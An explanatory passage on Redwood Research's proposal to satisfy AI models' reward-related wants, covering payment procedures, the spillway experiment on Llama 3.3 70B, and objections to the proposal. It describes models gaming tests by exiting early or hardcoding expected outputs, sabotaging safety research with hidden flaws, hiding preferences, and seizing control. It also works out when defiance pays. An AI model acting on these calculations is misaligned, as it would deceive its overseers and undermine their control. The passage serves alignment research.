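1. Take a task like those the model will do in deployment.
2. Choose a neutral outcome for a model that gets caught, such as no payment or the average reward from recent training. Making this outcome as bad as possible would amount to a threat.
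3. Offer the model a choice between a guaranteed payment S, with an optional bonus for good work, and a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most. If it loses the gamble, it gets the neutral outcome.
4. Adjust S until the model is roughly indifferent between the two.
5. Repeat this on other tasks until the developers can predict the right payment for a new one.

Suppose the best cheap outcome is a $100 donation to a charity. A model that values every dollar equally would be indifferent at S = $99. If it values a donation of x dollars at 1 − exp(−x/20), so that each additional dollar adds less, it would be indifferent at about $82.

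Some models might prefer the gamble however large the guaranteed payment. Mallen would pay such a model with a lottery, whose chance of bringing the best outcome is

0.99 + 0.01 × task score

if the model cooperates and zero if it gets caught. With a task score of 0.5, the chance is 99.5%.

The procedure works only for wants that developers can satisfy separately on each task. If a model wants them to store its weights permanently, they can't honestly offer this in one trial and withhold it in the next. They would have to ask the model what it wants or use hypothetical choices.

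### When defiance still pays

Let the neutral outcome be worth 0 to the model and the best cheap outcome 1. The payment is then worth 0.99. Let c be the model's confidence that its developers will pay, and q its estimate of the chance that defying them would succeed. If we leave out the bonus and assume that a failed attempt brings the neutral outcome, the two choices are worth

- cooperating: 0.99 × c
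- defying: q × 1.

The model gains from defiance only if q is greater than 0.99c. Without the payment, the threshold could be much lower. If honest work brought an average of only 0.4, for example, the model would gain from defiance whenever q was above 40%. The payment discourages gambling in the same way as utility that levels off.

This calculation assumes that success brings nothing better than the best outcome that takes few resources to provide. The last column of the table shows the result if success also achieves an ambitious goal worth nine times as much.

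| Confidence that developers will pay | Defiance pays if its chance of success is above | The same, with an ambitious goal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 89% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 5.0% |

The model acts on its own estimate of q, which may be too high. Mallen notes that current models often confidently attempt tasks they can't reliably finish. The test for finding S wouldn't reveal this overconfidence, because it states the odds, whereas a model planning to defy its developers has to judge its own ability.

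A vastly more capable model might also be right to think that an attempt to take control would almost certainly succeed. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a later post by Mallen, argues that taking control could then become the most reliable way to satisfy even a want that needs few resources. The capped agent that keeps guarding its camera is a similar case. Mallen accepts that satiation would not keep such a model under control.

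### Two conversations with Claude Opus 4.6

Mallen tried a simple version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. He gave it a draft of his proposal, asked why the Stamp Act mattered to the American Revolution, and offered it a choice:

- a guaranteed $50 donation to a charity of its choice, plus $5 if it answered well
- a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most, with a spending limit of $50 in the first conversation and $60 in the second.

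In the first conversation, the model said it didn't think it had the kind of preferences the draft described. It then chose the donation, saying this seemed helpful and good for others. In the second, it answered the question but refused to choose. A summary of its reasoning included the line "I'm not a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up". Mallen thinks this may mean that the model saw such wants as something to avoid. He donated the $55 anyway.

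These conversations are almost no evidence of what the model wants. Mallen acknowledges that he set up the first choice badly, because a guaranteed $50 is at least as good as a 90% chance of something worth up to $50. The second choice had a milder version of the same fault, because a model that cared only about donations and expected to answer well would get $55 from the first option and an average of $54 from the second.

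Mallen also never varied the payment, so he couldn't find a point of indifference, and he used a 90% chance instead of 99%. He had access only to the public chat window, so he couldn't offer the model reward in training. The draft described what he was looking for, and reading it could have influenced the model's answers.

No other test of the payment procedure appears to exist. In his later post, Mallen himself calls satiation "currently quite speculative".

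### Training a want that can be satisfied

Satisfying a model's want for reward can't stop reward hacking that comes from habit. A model that has learned to exit a program before the tests can fail may do so even when its score is guaranteed. In Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026), Anders Cairns Woodruff and Mallen suggest giving the model a single wish for high scores before reinforcement learning begins. If flawed rewards then teach the model to cheat, training may strengthen this wish instead of many separate habits or a more dangerous motive. The term "spillway" comes from the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam.

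The wish should have several features:

- It concerns only the score on the current task, and a score of 1 satisfies it completely.
- The model believes its developers when they tell it how they will score its work.
- The wish stays the same throughout deployment unless the developers change it.
- The model ignores scores offered by anyone else.

The score is whatever the developers' scoring function would give the model's work, not a number stored somewhere. Woodruff and Mallen compare it to a grade, since a student who cares about having earned an A has still earned it if the teacher writes down a B by mistake. A model that wants this score would gain nothing by overwriting a stored number, so the definition removes one reason to wirehead. But the model could still gain by exploiting flaws in the scoring function, and during training it is supposed to do so when it can't earn full marks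 honestly.

In deployment, the developers set the reward function to return 1 whatever the model does. Suppose a user asks for a program and the model can't make it pass the tests. During training, the model would exit early to get full reward, but in deployment it already has full reward, so it can keep trying and tell the user if it fails.

Anthropic's researchers had reduced the spread of misbehaviour with training prompts that presented reward hacks as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. Woodruff and Mallen point out that some models trained this way still cheat. They suspect that a model may learn to ignore the prompt, because the prompt recommends cheating every time and the model can earn the same reward without reading it. Changing what the model wants before training might work better, and developers could use both methods.

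### The first spillway experiment

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports a test on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. The researchers first trained the model on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI that wants high scores and is satisfied by a score of 1. They then gave the model 200 examples in which PRISM-4 hadn't yet received its score and cheated to get it.

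The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems. Each problem had one incorrect test, so a correct program couldn't earn the reward, but the model could see the tests and write a program that just returned the expected answers. The prompt stated that the model's wish was unsatisfied. Afterwards, the researchers gave the model ten new problems and told it that it would score 1 whatever it did.

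| Training | Cheating on the new problems |
|---|---|
| Spillway | about 10% |
| Spillway without the 200 examples | about 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | about 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that named the exact cheat | about 0% |

The comparison is biased towards the spillway, because the models trained with inoculation prompts got no documents or examples beforehand. The spillway examples also showed the same kind of cheating that reinforcement learning later rewarded. Developers won't always know in advance how a model will cheat, and if they do, they can often detect and penalise the cheating.

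Readers commenting on *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* offered a simpler explanation for the 10%. The model may have learned to cheat after one prompt and not after another, without having any wish that the second prompt satisfied. They suggested using prompts that differ by only a few words, and training a model on the 200 examples without the documents to see whether the documents mattered.

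One of the researchers' observations supports this explanation. On easy problems with correct tests, the model still cheated when told that its wish was unsatisfied. A model that wanted both to get a high score and to help would have written an honest program, because that would have met both aims. The researchers blame the 200 examples, all of which showed cheating, and suggest adding examples where honest work earns full marks.

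The documents may also do less than the proposal needs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents doesn't prevent the wider misbehaviour that can follow when a model learns to hack its reward. This misbehaviour is one of the main dangers the spillway is meant to reduce. However, Woodruff and Mallen list other ways to instil the wish, including changes to the model's original training.

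### Whether a satisfied model still tries

A wish for reward may keep a model working after its program has failed the tests ten times. Once developers satisfy that wish, the model's other motives have more influence, and some may favour stopping early. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that 20 language models tended to avoid tedious work when choosing between tasks they then had to perform.

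Mallen replies that developers can measure any loss of effort before deployment, and perhaps remove it with a little more training. He also argues that a loss of effort would be partly reassuring, because a model that pursued reward single-mindedly would keep working for the bonus. One that slackens may not want reward strongly enough to seize control for it. But the extra training could bring back the original problem by teaching the model to care so much about the bonus that the guaranteed reward no longer satisfies it.

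A bonus also gives the model a reason to make its work look better than it is. For research that nobody can check, Mallen would consider dropping the bonus and relying on the model's wish to help. The spillway experiment couldn't test for a loss of usefulness, because all its training problems were faulty and the model learned nothing useful from them.

Another possibility is that satisfying a model's reward-related wants barely affects what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether a model performs better when success brings an outcome it ranks highly, and reported a gap between models' preferences and their behaviour. If this gap also applies to satiation, satisfying those wants would do little to reduce a model's effort, but threatening to stop would do little to deter defiance.

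### Hidden preferences and doubtful promises

A model may hide a wish for reward because it expects its developers to disapprove or trust it less. Mallen suggests that developers treat such wishes as no more shameful than hunger and judge the model by its choices on real tasks rather than by what it says about itself.

This requires the choices to be reasonably stable. *AI Revealed Preferences* found stable preferences between tasks, which were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. However, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices changed with how the researchers presented the options. The payment that makes a model indifferent could therefore depend on the wording of the offer, and developers would need to test several wordings.

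The model may also doubt that developers will give it the rewards they promise. Developers can change its beliefs through training, so it has reason to distrust any apparent memory of past rewards. It might also expect them to stop providing rewards once they no longer need its trust. Mallen proposes that developers keep every promise, including those made in experiments, and set up systems that make promises hard to break.

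The draft prompt for a spillway model offers the model access to its scoring function so that it can check that the score is always 1. The prompt also says that earlier copies of the model behaved much better under this arrangement. Developers would have to confirm this before they could honestly include it in the prompt.

A model that is easy to satisfy is also easy for others to bribe. Satiation gives some protection, because a model that already has almost everything it wants gains little from an outsider's offer. But a model trained to believe its developers could be vulnerable to anyone who convincingly poses as one of them.

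### What the model wants once it is satisfied

Mallen's most serious objection to his own proposal is that satisfying a harmless want may leave a dangerous one driving the model's behavior. He imagines a model whose motivation is 90% a harmless want that is easy to satisfy and 10% an ambitious goal its developers would oppose. If the developers satisfy the harmless want, the ambitious goal will determine most of what the model does.

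Suppose a full score is worth 0.9 to this model and its ambitious goal is worth 0.1. It can achieve the goal by putting a flaw in some safety research, but this would lower its score by a fifth. If its score depends on the work, it would lose 0.18 and gain 0.1, so it does the research honestly. But if its score is guaranteed, it adds the flaw because it has nothing to lose.

The risk of losing the payment still restrains the model. If getting caught would leave it with nothing, honest work is worth 0.9 and exploiting the flaw is worth 1 × (1 − d), where d is the chance of getting caught. The model therefore does honest work whenever d is above 10%. A model that cared only about the ambitious goal would accept a much higher chance of getting caught, because honest work would bring it nothing.

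The same calculation favours satiation if the remaining 10% is a wish to help. Suppose exploiting the flaw would raise the model's score by a fifth but make the research useless. With an ordinary score, the model gains 0.18 by cheating and loses 0.1, so it cheats. With a guaranteed score, cheating gains it nothing and still loses 0.1, so it does the work properly.

Developers therefore need to know what the model wants besides reward, which is harder to discover than its wish for reward. Satiation could make these other wants even harder to discover. A satisfied model misbehaves less often, so developers have fewer natural examples to study, and they may dismiss a serious warning sign as another harmless want.

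A spillway might also crowd out the wish to help. A wish for high scores is enough to earn full reward in training, so a model could learn to behave well only because doing so scores well. Woodruff and Mallen hope that a deeply trained wish to help would survive, or that developers could preserve it by mixing in other training, but they have no experimental evidence yet.

Developers could instead explain to the model that exploiting a flawed training task is acceptable, so that it can do so without changing its values. This avoids giving it two competing goals. Woodruff replies that a model taught to protect its values in this way might also protect bad ones. He thinks a model that mainly wants reward would be easier to notice and less likely to cooperate with copies of itself against its developers, but he is unsure which approach is better.

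Mallen thinks the case for satiation is strongest for models that mostly want to help, are too weak to take control, and do careless safety research because they are chasing scores. He suggests that even if developers can't rule out that a model has an ambitious goal, they might satisfy only some copies of it, so that their safety research doesn't all depend on the same guess about what the model wants.
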